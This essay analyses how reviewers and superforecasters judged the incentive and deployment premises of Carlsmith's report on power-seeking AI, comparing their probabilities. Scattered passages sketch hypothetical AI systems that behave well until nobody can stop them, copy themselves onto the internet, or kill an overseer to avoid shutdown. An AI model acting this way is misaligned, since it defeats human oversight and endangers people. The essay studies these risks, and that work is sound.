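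By either measure, the reviewers disagreed less about incentives than about nearly everything else. Deployment is somewhere in the middle.

### How the superforecasters worked

Open Philanthropy had picked all these reviewers for their knowledge or their views. It also paid for the opinions of superforecasters, who are picked for their forecasting accuracy. It recommended a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment for them to review Carlsmith's report and make their own predictions on its questions. The FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed.

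Twenty-one superforecasters took part in the first stage. The spreadsheet labels ten of them AI experts and eleven non-experts. In September 2022 each completed nearly the same survey as the earlier reviewers, working alone, plus a question about whether multiplying so many premises distorts the result. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where the forecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and change their answers. Other superforecasters added their own judgments. Good Judgment reopened the questions in May 2023 for final updates, and its final figure for each question is the median of everyone's latest forecast.

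The superforecasters' final medians are higher than Carlsmith's figures on the first three premises and lower on the last three. They gave 90% to the incentive premise (Carlsmith gave 80%), 25% to the deployment premise (65%), 5% to disempowerment (40%), and 40% to the premise that disempowerment would be a catastrophe (95%). Their overall estimate was 1%.

The individual answers from September 2022 varied widely around those medians. On incentives they ranged from 20% to 100%, and nine of the 21 were within ten points of Carlsmith. On deployment they ranged from 0.001% to 100%, and only two were within ten points of him, both at 60%. Two others were higher, and the remaining seventeen were at 50% or lower, including seven below 10%. Two forecasters were certain that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems but put the deployment premise at 1% and 0.001%.

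The people labelled AI experts gave the deployment premise a median of 13.5%, compared with 40% for the non-experts. The experts were slightly more confident about the incentives premise, at 89.5% compared with 82%. With ten people in one group and eleven in the other, these differences could easily be due to chance. But they do count against the explanation that the superforecasters gave low numbers because they didn't know enough about AI to be worried.

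The reasons behind the lowest figures are harder to check. Four of the 21 forecasters declined to let Good Judgment publish their reviews. Three of those four, including the one who gave 0.001%, are among the seven who put deployment below 10%.

### Why the medians changed between rounds

The spreadsheet's medians for the superforecasters differ from the May 2023 figures because they come from the September 2022 forecasts, which each person made in isolation. By May 2023 the forecasters had seen each other's arguments and the group had new members. The credence on incentives rose from 85% to 90%, and the one on deployment fell from 30% to 25%. The credences on disempowerment and catastrophe changed more, falling from 13.5% to 5% and from 76.5% to 40% respectively.

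Discussion may have changed people's minds between the two rounds, but the medians could also have shifted because different people joined. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, between the rounds, may also help explain why the median for feasibility by 2070 rose from 67.5% to 80%. Timing also complicates the comparison with the other reviewers. Aschenbrenner dated his answers 10 August 2021, more than a year before the superforecasters started and 21 months before they finished.

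In the later round, the group's estimates were slightly further from Carlsmith's on both premises. The gap grew from 5 points to 10 on incentives and from 35 to 40 on deployment.

### Why the final medians multiply to 0.2% and not 1%

The six final medians give

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%, a fifth of the group's overall estimate of 1%. Neither figure is a mistake. The 1% is the median of the forecasters' overall answers, and the median of a set of products generally isn't the product of the medians, because the person in the middle on one question may be far from the middle on another.

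For example, suppose three forecasters judge two premises. Ann gives 10% to both, Ben gives 90% and 40%, and Cara gives 40% and 90%. The median on each premise is 40%, and multiplying the two medians gives 16%. But the forecasters' own products are 1%, 36% and 36%, so none of them believes 16%, and the median of their products is 36%.

The overall estimates weren't always the product of the six credences either. In the first round, one superforecaster's credences multiply to about 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. Another's multiply to less than 0.01%, but their overall estimate was 5%. A third gave an overall estimate of "20% or around 0%".

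The mismatch can also run the other way. The September 2022 medians multiply to about 0.9%, which is higher than the median overall estimate of 0.3% from the same round. It would therefore be a mistake to take the gap between 0.2% and 1% as proof that the forecasters secretly believed in a higher risk than their premises implied. (Whether multiplying premises biases people downwards is a separate argument, and it needs better evidence than this.)

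Multiplying the medians is still a rough guide to where the superforecasters and Carlsmith differ. The superforecasters' medians for the first four premises give about a 10% chance that misaligned, power-seeking systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's credences give about 14%. These figures are surprisingly close, given how different the two deployment credences are, because the superforecasters were more confident about each of the three earlier premises. Including the disempowerment premise lowers their figure to about 0.5% and his to about 5%. Most of the difference in the overall estimates comes from this premise, which concerns whether people can recover after the damage is done.

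The superforecasters also answered some questions outside the six premises. They gave a 12% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI with human-level ability across the board, would exist by 2043, a 40% chance by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100. If AGI existed by 2070, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would lead to human extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. This is consistent with their 1% estimate because the 6% covers another 130 years and assumes that AGI arrives. The 1% answers a narrower question than how much risk they think AI poses overall.

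### Why Carlsmith updated only somewhat

In 2023 Carlsmith wrote that the results had shifted his views somewhat, but not heavily. He gave three reasons why they hadn't shifted more. The written arguments in the reviews hadn't changed his mind much. He wasn't sure how far to defer to the superforecasters' numbers without arguments he found persuasive, especially on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. And he already knew that many thoughtful people who had considered AI risk thought it was lower than he did, so he had partly allowed for that before the forecasts came in.

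He was least willing to defer on the last premise, that it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to disempower people permanently. This seemed to him largely a question of ethics, and being good at predicting events does not obviously make someone good at answering ethical questions.

But he did accept that the forecasts should lower his confidence somewhat. Higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, so lower numbers had to make him less worried. The more strongly he expected lower numbers, the less they should move him. Suppose he put the risk at 10% and thought it 80% likely that the superforecasters would come out lower than him. If similar or higher numbers would have taken him to 14%, then lower numbers should take him only to 9%, because 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10. He made no explicit forecast of the result, but thought he would have considered lower numbers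 more likely.

His first reason for holding back is weaker than it looks, as he partly admits. Two people can agree on every consideration and still disagree about how much weight each deserves. Good forecasters may be better than others mainly at this weighing, and their written arguments may not show it. If so, finding those arguments unpersuasive is only weak evidence against their numbers.

His second reason has since gained some indirect support. Carlsmith compared himself to some of the specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022. The tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments, but the two groups still disagreed about the chance of human extinction when it ended. One participant told Carlsmith that barely any arguing had happened in their subgroup. The Forecasting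 Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' accuracy on 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that they performed about equally well overall. This removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters on AI risk, namely that they forecast better in general, but it gives no reason to prefer the specialists. Accuracy on questions about the next three years is also weak evidence of who is right about 2070.

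### How far these numbers can be trusted

The answers are good evidence of what these particular people thought when they gave them. For instance, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel both accepted the incentive premise and still put the overall risk far below 1%. A few examples are enough to show that someone can hold both views, however the examples were chosen, but they can't establish what share of AI researchers, philosophers or forecasters would agree.

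With only eleven answers per question, one more answer can change the median. If the academic economist whose review stayed private had given the incentive premise a low probability, the reviewers' median would have fallen from 80% to 72.5%. For the deployment premise, one more answer could have put the median anywhere from 64% to 72.5%.

Choosing people for their forecasting records doesn't remove the problem. Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record of accuracy, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section over a few weekly meetings. Some of its members joined through social connections, which by its own account left the group a bit skewed towards effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. The superforecasters came to the report by a different route, but they still had to be recruited and agree to spend time on it.

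Carlsmith's own figures probably influenced estimates for the incentive premise more than estimates for the deployment premise. Four reviewers gave exactly his number for the incentive premise, but the superforecasters' estimates for the deployment premise were far from his.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the premises are imprecise. Its questionnaire asked for rough probabilities on "imprecisely operationalized claims", on the grounds that even a rough number is better than a word like "plausible". That is reasonable, but two people may be judging different claims whether or not their numbers agree. One superforecaster gave two forecasts for every question, one for each of two definitions of strategic awareness. The two forecasts differed enough to distort the group's medians, and Carlsmith averaged them. Among the first twelve reviewers, Lifland and Thorstad asked for a clearer account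 of strategic awareness, and Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the whole definition of APS systems.

The superforecasters gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance that AGI would exist by then, which shows how much a definition can matter. Carlsmith pointed out that the two estimates are technically compatible because the thresholds differ, but he left open whether that difference justifies so large a gap.

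The disempowerment premise divided the reviewers most, and Garfinkel found it hard to picture. He asked whether it would cover the world in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, where emulated human minds run the economy, and could see a case for either answer. Carlsmith replied that it depended partly on whether the emulations count as human, and that a takeover through trades everyone had agreed to would be "kind of an edge case". Two reviewers who expected the same future could give very different numbers if only one of them counted such cases.

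Garfinkel and Carlsmith both gave 80% on incentives, but here too the two credences may not be about the same set of systems. After the reviews came out, they discussed what planning is and found that they meant different things by it. For Garfinkel, a planner in the strict sense can improve a decision by thinking for longer, without any new training. AlphaGo can do this when it searches through possible moves, but he thought the same network couldn't do it without the search, when it picks a move in one pass. Carlsmith's looser definition requires only something like a simulation inside the system that helps determine what it does, and he thought a network could in principle do that in a single pass. By his standard, more of the systems that companies might want to build would count as planners.

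## Why reviewers disagreed about the incentives to build agentic planners

Thorstad gave the incentive premise a credence of 20%, the lowest of any reviewer. He thought it 75% likely that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, ten points more than Carlsmith did, but he doubted that people would have strong reasons to build them.

Carlsmith's spreadsheet of the reviews summarizes each reviewer's main objections, and two of Thorstad's bear on this premise. He wanted a clearer account of agentic planning, and of how much a system must understand about power before it counts as strategically aware. Carlsmith doesn't connect either request to the 20%, but the second could plausibly have led to a low number.

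Two people who agree about the demand for planners could still land near Carlsmith's 80% and Thorstad's 20% on the incentive premise if they define strategic awareness differently. For example, an AI system that plans routes and purchases for a delivery firm may represent quite well how owning more warehouses would affect the firm, but not represent who can switch the system off. A reader who counts this as strategic awareness will find the incentive premise easy to accept. Another reader might require the system to model its own position too, including the people who run it. To illustrate with invented numbers, both readers might give 90% to strong demand for planners. If the first thinks it 90% likely that those planners will also need awareness in the loose sense, that reader's credence in the premise is 81%. If the second gives 25% to awareness in the strict sense, the credence is 22.5%.

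Thorstad also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek power. That doubt can't easily explain his 20%, because someone who thinks planners would rarely seek power should consider them safer and so expect stronger incentives to build them.

### The other low figures

Four more reviewers gave the premise a lower credence than Carlsmith did. Levinstein gave 65%, and Nanda and the two anonymous reviewers gave 50%. Anonymous 1 thought demand for machine learning might slow down, which is a direct reason to doubt the premise. Anonymous 2 had doubts about the definition of APS systems and wanted more discussion of the other technology that would exist alongside them. The main objections that Carlsmith lists for Levinstein and Nanda concern other parts of the argument, such as warning shots and the balance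 of power between aligned and misaligned systems. The three answers of 50% don't necessarily reflect a shared view, because a person can arrive at 50% by weighing the evidence or because they can't tell what they are supposed to be judging.

Of the 21 superforecasters who answered alone in September 2022, eight put the incentives premise below 80%, one at 80% and twelve above 80%. The lowest figure, 20%, came from someone who also thought APS systems only 15% likely to be feasible. But the next two, 30% and 40%, came from people who put feasibility at 70% and 90%, so their doubts about incentives, like Thorstad's, weren't just doubts about the technology.

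### Whether useful work needs planning

Garfinkel gave the same 80% as Carlsmith but for a different reason. He was persuaded by the argument from available techniques, that general planners may be the most efficient way to automate many jobs. He didn't think planning made systems inherently more useful. In principle, any useful behaviour could come from learning alone, given enough experience. For example, a version of AlphaGo that never looked ahead could match the standard version if it played enough games.

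But in many fields, developers couldn't give a system enough real-world practice, and they couldn't write good enough simulations by hand for every field. Garfinkel therefore expected it to be very valuable for AI systems to work out what to do inside AI-generated simulations, which he would normally call planning. So despite his doubts about the usefulness of planners, his reasoning still implies a strong commercial reason to build them.

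Carlsmith replied that some tasks basically require planning, however much training a system has had. He imagined a system that arrives on a new planet and has limited time to build a working car out of the strange materials it finds there. It is hard to see how the system could do this without modelling its surroundings, predicting the results of possible actions and choosing between them.

Much of this dispute is about the word "planning", which Garfinkel used more strictly than Carlsmith did. Suppose a system learned, purely from real-world trial and error, to model outcomes before acting. Even if they agreed about everything the system did, Carlsmith would call it a planner, while Garfinkel would say its training involved no planning. The empirical part of the dispute is about how often valuable jobs offer too little experience for a system to learn them directly, and how well systems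 that don't look ahead cope with unfamiliar situations.

Garfinkel was less sure that planning would appear as a byproduct of training. He said the most relevant evidence would be models that perform dramatically better when given more "time to think". Some evidence of this kind came in 2024, when OpenAI reported that its o1 model did better on hard problems the longer it reasoned before answering. The model writes out intermediate steps and uses them as input for the next ones, which resembles the simple feedback that Garfinkel thought might be enough for planning to develop. But OpenAI deliberately trained o1 to reason at length, so the result is better evidence that thinking ahead is useful than that it develops as a byproduct of training.

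Aschenbrenner, also at 80%, put the most weight on usefulness, for an economic reason. He thought AI systems that only answer questions would probably still complement human labour rather than replace it. People would have to act on the answers, so the number of people would limit how much got done. Explosive economic growth might therefore require systems that act for themselves, in which case the incentives to build them would be enormous.

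The strength of this argument depends on how likely explosive growth is. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023), Carlsmith noted that markets and academic economists generally don't seem to think extreme growth from AI is as likely as he does, and he gave this as one reason for becoming somewhat more sceptical of his own view. Without explosive growth, companies could still want planners because they do a job more cheaply. That might be enough for the premise, but it is a weaker incentive than the one Aschenbrenner had in mind.

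The two reviewers at 90% add less on this point. In Carlsmith's summaries, Kokotajlo thought the incentives highly likely, while Lifland gave a higher probability than Carlsmith but, like Thorstad, asked for a clearer account of strategic awareness. Readers have to decide for themselves what the term means, and Lifland and Thorstad ended up 70 points apart, which suggests that the vagueness doesn't consistently raise or lower estimates.

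### One planner or thousands of parts

People who agree that the work needs planning may still disagree about what counts as the planner. Garfinkel noted that developing the International Space Station took thousands of people with different skills and many separate pieces of software, and he would bet that science and engineering done by AI will also be modular to a significant degree. He suggested that it might be better to define APS systems to exclude a loose network of thousands of models.

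Under that narrower definition, fewer systems would count as APS, so a reader could lower their credence in the incentive premise without changing their forecast of what companies would build. Carlsmith was reluctant to narrow the definition because he worried people would say that they expected a modular future and that the report's problems therefore didn't apply. He agreed that a network may behave differently from an individual. Google is an agent in some sense, but anyone who treats it as a very large human will often mispredict its behaviour.

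He also doubted that modularity would keep planning out of the individual modules. If developers have to train basic cognitive skills because they can't write them by hand, much of the useful thinking probably happens inside the trained modules. Developers might still be able to restrict each module, for example by limiting its goals to its immediate task, so that only the assembled system plans. Garfinkel was more optimistic about that scenario, and Carlsmith agreed.

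### Whether the work needs strategic awareness

Aschenbrenner thought "a lot (most?)" of the action was in strategic awareness. The long-range planning it involves seemed to him much harder than human-level language use, so he expected APS systems to come later than other extremely capable AI. If he is right about the order, companies will already have powerful language models and specialised systems by the time they can build an APS system, and their incentive to build one will depend on how much it adds to these.

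Carlsmith thought an APS system's ability to carry out sophisticated plans and understand the wider situation would add a lot in areas such as science, persuasion and AI research. But he called this advantage "highly plausible to me, but not guaranteed", and said that if it didn't exist, that would count against the incentive premise.

Soares gave no figure for incentives because he worked from the report's shorter version of the argument, which leaves that premise out. He did question whether strategic awareness matters much. If people succeed in using AI to end the period of greatest danger, he gave about even odds that the systems they use will be strategically aware. On this view, one of the most important uses of AI may not require strategic awareness.

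Carlsmith agreed that this was possible. He had included strategic awareness because his argument about danger depends on it, since a system that doesn't represent what power would bring can't notice reasons to seek it. But a property can be essential to the danger without being something customers need, so the incentive premise requires separate evidence that useful systems will have strategic awareness.

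Soares also set a much lower bar for what counts as planning. His example was designing a tiny machine out of proteins. In an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, only a few atoms at the binding site matter to the result an engineer wants. A system that only predicts where all the atoms will go can spend its effort on the wrong ones, but to produce a working design it has to concentrate on what affects the outcome. Soares would call that planning in pursuit of an objective. He compared asking for a working plan from a system that ignores consequences to asking for an accurate drawing of a maze from someone who hasn't looked at it.

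Carlsmith was fairly sympathetic, but asked whether a system could do such work in a "sphexish" way, with behaviour that looks purposeful but is rigid, like that of *Sphex* wasps. AlphaStar, for example, can carry out clever plans in StarCraft that wouldn't generalise to strategy elsewhere. If advanced engineering can be done this way, there could be huge demand for planning in Soares's sense and little for strategic awareness. Soares didn't expect this to be feasible, but said that if it were, pursuing it should immediately become the top priority.

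Garfinkel thought that if planning emerges in training without anyone designing it, preventing strategic awareness would probably be very hard in some circumstances. If engineers build the planning process deliberately, he was less confident that the threatening kinds of awareness would be unavoidable, though he still expected avoiding them to be very difficult. An autonomous weapon, for example, has to predict that some of its actions will kill people. It may be hard to build one that predicts everything relevant in a battle but can't predict that killing its overseer would stop the overseer from shutting it down.

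The essay *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* assumes that awareness comes with capability. It argues that a system better than the best humans at military, business and political strategy would be able to model power accurately. This is convincing for strategy, but less so for scientific research and engineering, which are also on Carlsmith's list of advanced capabilities. A system might excel in those fields while knowing little about who controls what. Demand for awareness may therefore be doubtful in protein design software, even if it is nearly certain in military planning software.

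Strategic awareness doesn't imply ambition. Garfinkel pointed out that a couch potato who mostly plays video games at home is still a strategically aware planner, since they may consider going to the gym and decide against it. Carlsmith agreed, and made a similar point about a perfect butler, who plans with strategic awareness on someone else's behalf. A company that wants a modest, obliging assistant may therefore want two of the three APS properties, planning and strategic awareness, without wanting anything that sounds like a power-seeker.

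Carlsmith could have used a longer definition to specify how much a system must know to count as strategically aware, but whether that knowledge improves performance on a given job is an empirical question. In principle, developers could answer it by comparing systems that have the knowledge with systems that don't, although it may be hard to remove the knowledge without damaging other abilities.

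### What makes an incentive strong

Later, on the online forum LessWrong, one commenter mocked Carlsmith's estimate for including "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". Another replied that this was false as stated. The report gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems, which is different from the chance that anyone will try. An APS system must also have advanced capabilities and strategic awareness, in addition to being agentic. The first commenter accepted the correction.

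Carlsmith's 80% is his credence that there will be strong incentives to build agentic planners, and the chance that someone tries to build them could be higher. If strong incentives would lead at least one group to try, the chance of an attempt is above 80%, because people might also build such systems without strong incentives, for instance out of scientific curiosity, as Carlsmith mentions in his replies to Soares. If someone would try in half of the worlds where the premise is false, the chance of an attempt would be 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5, or 90%. The commenter's complaint would be fair if Carlsmith had given 80% to an attempt.

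The person who made the correction also thought 80% was too low and put the premise at about 90%. A third commenter offered to bet against even that, suggesting spending of more than $1 billion a year towards building APS systems as a reasonable test. He had trouble thinking of any definition that people's efforts didn't already meet. The person who had proposed 90% replied that he had meant much more than $1 billion and was thinking of the point when APS systems become feasible. He was already very confident that people would pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system, and on further thought he might raise his estimate to 95%.

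His remaining doubt was about competition from other technology. By the time anyone can build an APS system, something that narrowly misses the definition might be more attractive. Suppose APS systems become feasible in 2040, but other AI already does all the intellectual work people used to do, and nobody finds a good reason to build an APS system until 2060. On a literal reading, this would still count as strong incentives by 2070. The corrector wanted to exclude such cases because the world would by then be very different from the one most readers have in mind.

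He also found it surprising that the report gives so little indication of what counts as "strong". That omission caused most of this part of the dispute. The two commenters agreed that people would pay huge sums for such a system, but gave different answers because one had a low threshold in mind and the other had a high threshold and a particular date. Once someone fixes an amount and a date, the only remaining question is how much people will spend, which is empirical.

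### Demand for agents in 2025 and 2026

Since the reviews, companies have begun to buy and use AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with some independence rather than just giving advice. Coding agents, for example, write, run and correct software.

AI developers also use agents themselves, especially to write code. Because they decide what to build next, their reliance on agents is fairly direct evidence of an incentive to build them.

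The tasks have also become much longer. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, measures how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It originally estimated this at about five minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. By late 2025 it was several hours for the best models. A software task of that length usually involves deciding what to do next, checking whether it worked, and changing approach, which is difficult without something like planning in Carlsmith's loose sense.

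Together, this evidence counts against one of the possibilities behind Carlsmith's remaining 20%, that specialised tools without planning abilities would do most of the valuable work. It is weaker evidence about strategic awareness. Neither a firm's decision to adopt agents nor the length of a coding task shows whether the agent did better because it understood what power would bring. Suppose a reader starts at 80% and divides the other 20% equally between doubts about planning and doubts about awareness. If the new evidence completely removed the doubts about planning, the reader's credence would rise to 80 ÷ 90, or about 89%. A reader whose doubts were all about awareness would have no reason to change their credence.

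Agentic planners might acquire strategic awareness through training, and the premise doesn't require customers to want it. But the definition of strategic awareness requires the models a system plans with to represent facts such as who controls its servers, and an agent can contain that information without using it to choose actions.

It is also uncertain whether today's agents meet the capability part of the APS definition. METR compares models with skilled people at a 50% success rate, whereas Carlsmith's standard is outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer significant power. He told Garfinkel that he had meant to measure this against the world of 2021, so systems might meet the standard without gaining much power if everyone else's defences have also improved. If current agents fall short of the definition, demand for them supports the premise only to the extent that their successors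 appeal to customers for the same reasons.

### The reviewers since then

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who both gave this premise 90%, have since moved their forecasts for AI coding earlier. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project, where they forecast AI progress, reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The project defines this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Because the definition depends on how much companies value AI, the forecasts are unusually relevant to incentives. But a coder could be that valuable without strategic awareness, and moving the date earlier doesn't mean they have raised their 90% estimates.

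The summary *AI probability trees* reports that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses his original numbers, but doesn't say which ones he would change. Thorstad has continued to criticise the wider argument, but his June 2026 paper is about whether artificial agents would seek power. He could be right about that even if companies have strong incentives to build them.

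## Why reviewers disagreed about whether dangerous systems would be deployed

Tarsney gave the deployment premise 40%, Thorstad gave it 30%, and the superforecasters' final median was 25%. These figures are low, given the assumption that unsafe APS systems are much easier to build than safe ones and still tempting to release. Anyone who gives such a figure must expect something to keep the damage below $1 trillion. Developers might resist the temptation, people might restrict or switch off the systems soon after release, or the systems might not be capable of that much harm.

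### Reasons to expect less damage

Tarsney was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith that people would avoid failures on this scale. Thorstad's doubts about instrumental convergence would explain his 0.1% on the alignment-difficulty premise better than his 30% on deployment, because he estimated the latter on the assumption that the unsafe systems would seek power. Those doubts could still have lowered his deployment figure if he thought the systems would seek power only mildly.

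The superforecasters' median on alignment difficulty was 58%, higher than Carlsmith's 40%, which suggests that their optimism as a group didn't come from expecting safe systems to be easy to build or unsafe ones to be easy to spot. They probably expected people to limit the harm later, and may have given more weight than Carlsmith did to his own reasons for hope, such as lawsuits, regulation and warning shots. Multiplying their medians on alignment difficulty and deployment gives about 15% for both premises together (0.58 × 0.25), compared with his 26%, so the gap on deployment alone overstates their disagreement.

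The anonymous software engineer gave the lowest figure, 10%, expecting warning shots and the corrections that follow to prevent failures this large. The engineer thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will ever be able to build an APS system. With fewer organisations involved, it should be easier to agree on rules and to see who has broken them. The engineer also thought developers might need better control over how AI systems make decisions before they can make the systems more capable.

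Wallace similarly suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely tied to knowing how to build an APS system, yet he put 95% on the deployment premise. He may have applied this optimistic idea to the earlier alignment-difficulty premise, which he gave only 30%. If so, that 30% covers the cases where his suspicion is wrong and people build systems whose goals they don't understand. The engineer seems to have applied more of this optimism to the deployment premise.

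Garfinkel gave the deployment premise 50% and largely agreed with Carlsmith's chapter on it. The reasons why people might use systems they know to be misaligned changed his mind more than anything else in the report, and he said the example of genetically engineered chimpanzees had helped. He was most optimistic about alignment difficulty, which he put at 15%, partly because he expected developers to notice bad behaviour during training.

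One reviewer asked what it would take for training on human feedback to turn a helpful personal assistant into a system that conquers the world. The system would have to pass through many intermediate stages, such as clumsy attempts to seize power or small acts of violence and manipulation, and the people giving feedback would have to keep rewarding this behavior. He was unsure whether AI that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or trousers that explode. Planes crash if engineers get something wrong. Someone could easily make exploding trousers on purpose by pouring gunpowder into the pockets, but no sensible way of making trousers would produce them by accident.

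Carlsmith replied that he worried much more about people rewarding good behaviour that a system produces for bad reasons than about them rewarding visibly bad behaviour. A system trained to do research might end up wanting to learn as much science as possible, and behave well only until nobody could stop it. Training would then reinforce the scheme along with the behaviour. He accepted that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen. Garfinkel thought people might miss the warning signs in a system that plans, because it could try out bad options in internal simulations that nobody can interpret.

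Garfinkel's 50% may be less firm than it looks. He couldn't tell whether to picture $1 trillion of damage as a financial crash, a pandemic, wrecked infrastructure or a policy that slows economic growth. Some of these would be much more frightening signs of a coming takeover than others, so he would rather have skipped the deployment premise and estimated permanent disempowerment directly. His figures for the two premises multiply to 15%, which probably reflects his view better than the 50% does. Carlsmith agreed that the threshold was ambiguous, and added that AI systems might even outgrow human institutions without causing any "damage", for instance by running a very successful economy of their own.

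Nanda's 63% is only slightly below Carlsmith's figure. Nanda thought the report treated release too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and paid too little attention to people's biases. Overconfident developers would release dangerous systems more often than developers who weighed the risks carefully, so this objection gives little reason for a lower number. He also thought warning shots should be a separate variable.

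### Whether rivals would keep misaligned systems in check

Aschenbrenner argued that the world already contains powerful misaligned agents and that competition restrains them. His examples were China, which he called probably power-seeking, and Amazon, whose aims differ from those of humanity as a whole. A misaligned APS system would likewise face rivals, including narrower AI systems built for cyber defence. People could also cut off its computing power, if necessary by intercepting chip shipments or bombing data centres.

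This argument bears on the disempowerment premise. Aschenbrenner wrote that people would very probably stop the system before it took over the world, but that his points didn't necessarily make damage on the scale of climate change less likely. He accordingly halved Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment but accepted his 65% for the deployment premise, reasoning that a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of damage without powerful AI.

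Carlsmith doubted that competition between AI systems would help humans. People keep each other in check, and no single person has taken over the world, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to humans as a whole. He imagined powerful AI systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These systems might balance each other perfectly, but people could no longer compete with any of them.

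In the part of the exchange that concerns the deployment premise, Carlsmith thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would correct every power grab short of a takeover. Carlsmith himself expected some to go uncorrected. For example, an AI system that copied itself onto the internet and quietly made money there might become just one of the many problems the world already deals with. Failures like this could add up to $1 trillion in damage without any one of them provoking a major response.

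Aschenbrenner also thought society was far too cautious about new technology. Regulators suspended a Covid vaccine over extremely rare side effects while the virus was spreading. No country ran trials in 2020 that deliberately infected vaccinated volunteers, although he thought such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given any country that ran them a huge advantage. If competition couldn't overcome caution then, it might not do so with AI. This argument could have lowered his deployment figure, though he didn't use it that way. Carlsmith found it helpful but pointed out that people have continued gain-of-function research, some of which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, despite the risks.

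Aschenbrenner expected companies to fix basic faults before release because a system that doesn't do roughly what its users want isn't useful. He therefore assigned most of his 40% credence on alignment difficulty to subtle misalignment, such as a system that promotes economic growth and neglects opera. He thought a system that hid hostile aims for 20 years was much less likely. Carlsmith didn't think misaligned systems fell mainly into these two groups. The chimpanzees in his thought experiment, for example, are neither subtly misaligned nor necessarily deceptive.

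### Reasons to expect the damage to happen

Soares suspected that much of his disagreement with Carlsmith was about the clause "superficially attractive to deploy". He thought a system wouldn't need to look very good to be deployed, because developers would feel they had little choice and persuade themselves that things were fine. In one example, a system draws up plans to kill everyone, and its developers retrain it until their shallow tests no longer show such plans. In another, employees see clear signs of misalignment but have too little influence to stop the project. In a third, a foreign state has a copy of the code and is already using it recklessly, so the team decides that its own release is the lesser danger.

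Carlsmith was less pessimistic about the first case. He would expect a much bigger reaction than another round of training if the head of a leading laboratory saw a literal plan to kill all humans, although he was less sure about subtler signs. He found the case of the foreign state "pretty imaginable". He also pointed out that some kinds of incompetence make people safer, such as distrusting strange new technology, overreacting to small accidents and regulating heavily, as people have with nuclear power.

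A stolen copy or a reckless rival makes a risky release more attractive, because holding back now leaves a developer worse off. The hypothetical company would release a system as long as misalignment seemed less than about 18% likely. If holding back would cost it twice what it would earn from a safe release, it would accept a chance of up to about 54%, even though the system looked no safer.

Lifland noted that the six premises miss cases where someone deploys a system that isn't even superficially attractive. Soares expected some catastrophes to happen this way, mostly through unintentional deployment. A reader who shares this worry could assign a low probability to the alignment-difficulty premise and still expect dangerous systems to be deployed.

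Separately from his main estimate, Soares gave rough probabilities for all six premises, including 100% for incentives and 95% for deployment. Adding these to the other reviewers' answers would leave the median on incentives at 80% and raise the median on deployment from 65% to 72.5%.

One reviewer thought things could go wrong if alignment took longer than the gap between the first team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody releasing one, even if alignment wasn't extraordinarily difficult. Carlsmith expected that gap to be more useful, with years of work on systems similar enough to the dangerous ones for developers to learn from them. He also expected delays before large-scale use, as with electricity and self-driving cars, and doubted that an army would put its first advanced AI in charge of nuclear weapons. He attributed these delays more to bureaucracy, regulation and fear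 of new technology than to developers' sense of responsibility. He expected developers to deploy a system in steps, giving it limited access, watching what happened and withdrawing access if necessary. Any step could be fatal, but he thought it misleading to imagine developers pressing a single red button with no idea what would follow.

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most directly about warning shots. Soares called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research. He saw no reason to think they would restrain AI, which has enormous business interests behind it, if they couldn't stop research that had dubious benefits and only a handful of academics behind it. He expected people to "squander" any warning they got. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought the reaction to Chernobyl and Three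 Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, was instructive too. He imagined a rogue AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. He thought this might lead to research bans, or even to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that it might, but thought it unlikely that a system would be powerful enough to do that much harm yet too weak to do worse.

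Most of that exchange concerns the disempowerment premise, because a failure that costs over $1 trillion already makes the deployment premise true. Only smaller failures can serve as warnings in time to keep it false. Three Mile Island is therefore better evidence about this premise than Carlsmith's imagined massacre. It favours the optimists, since a fairly small accident changed how people felt about a whole industry. The coronavirus favours the pessimists, since if $10 trillion of losses didn't change policy enough, a loss of $10 billion will probably change it even less.

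Kokotajlo gave the deployment premise 90%. He thought much of the optimism about AI depends on, or at least correlates with, expecting warning shots. He saw many ways in which suitable warnings might never come, and he was pessimistic about how people would respond to any that did.

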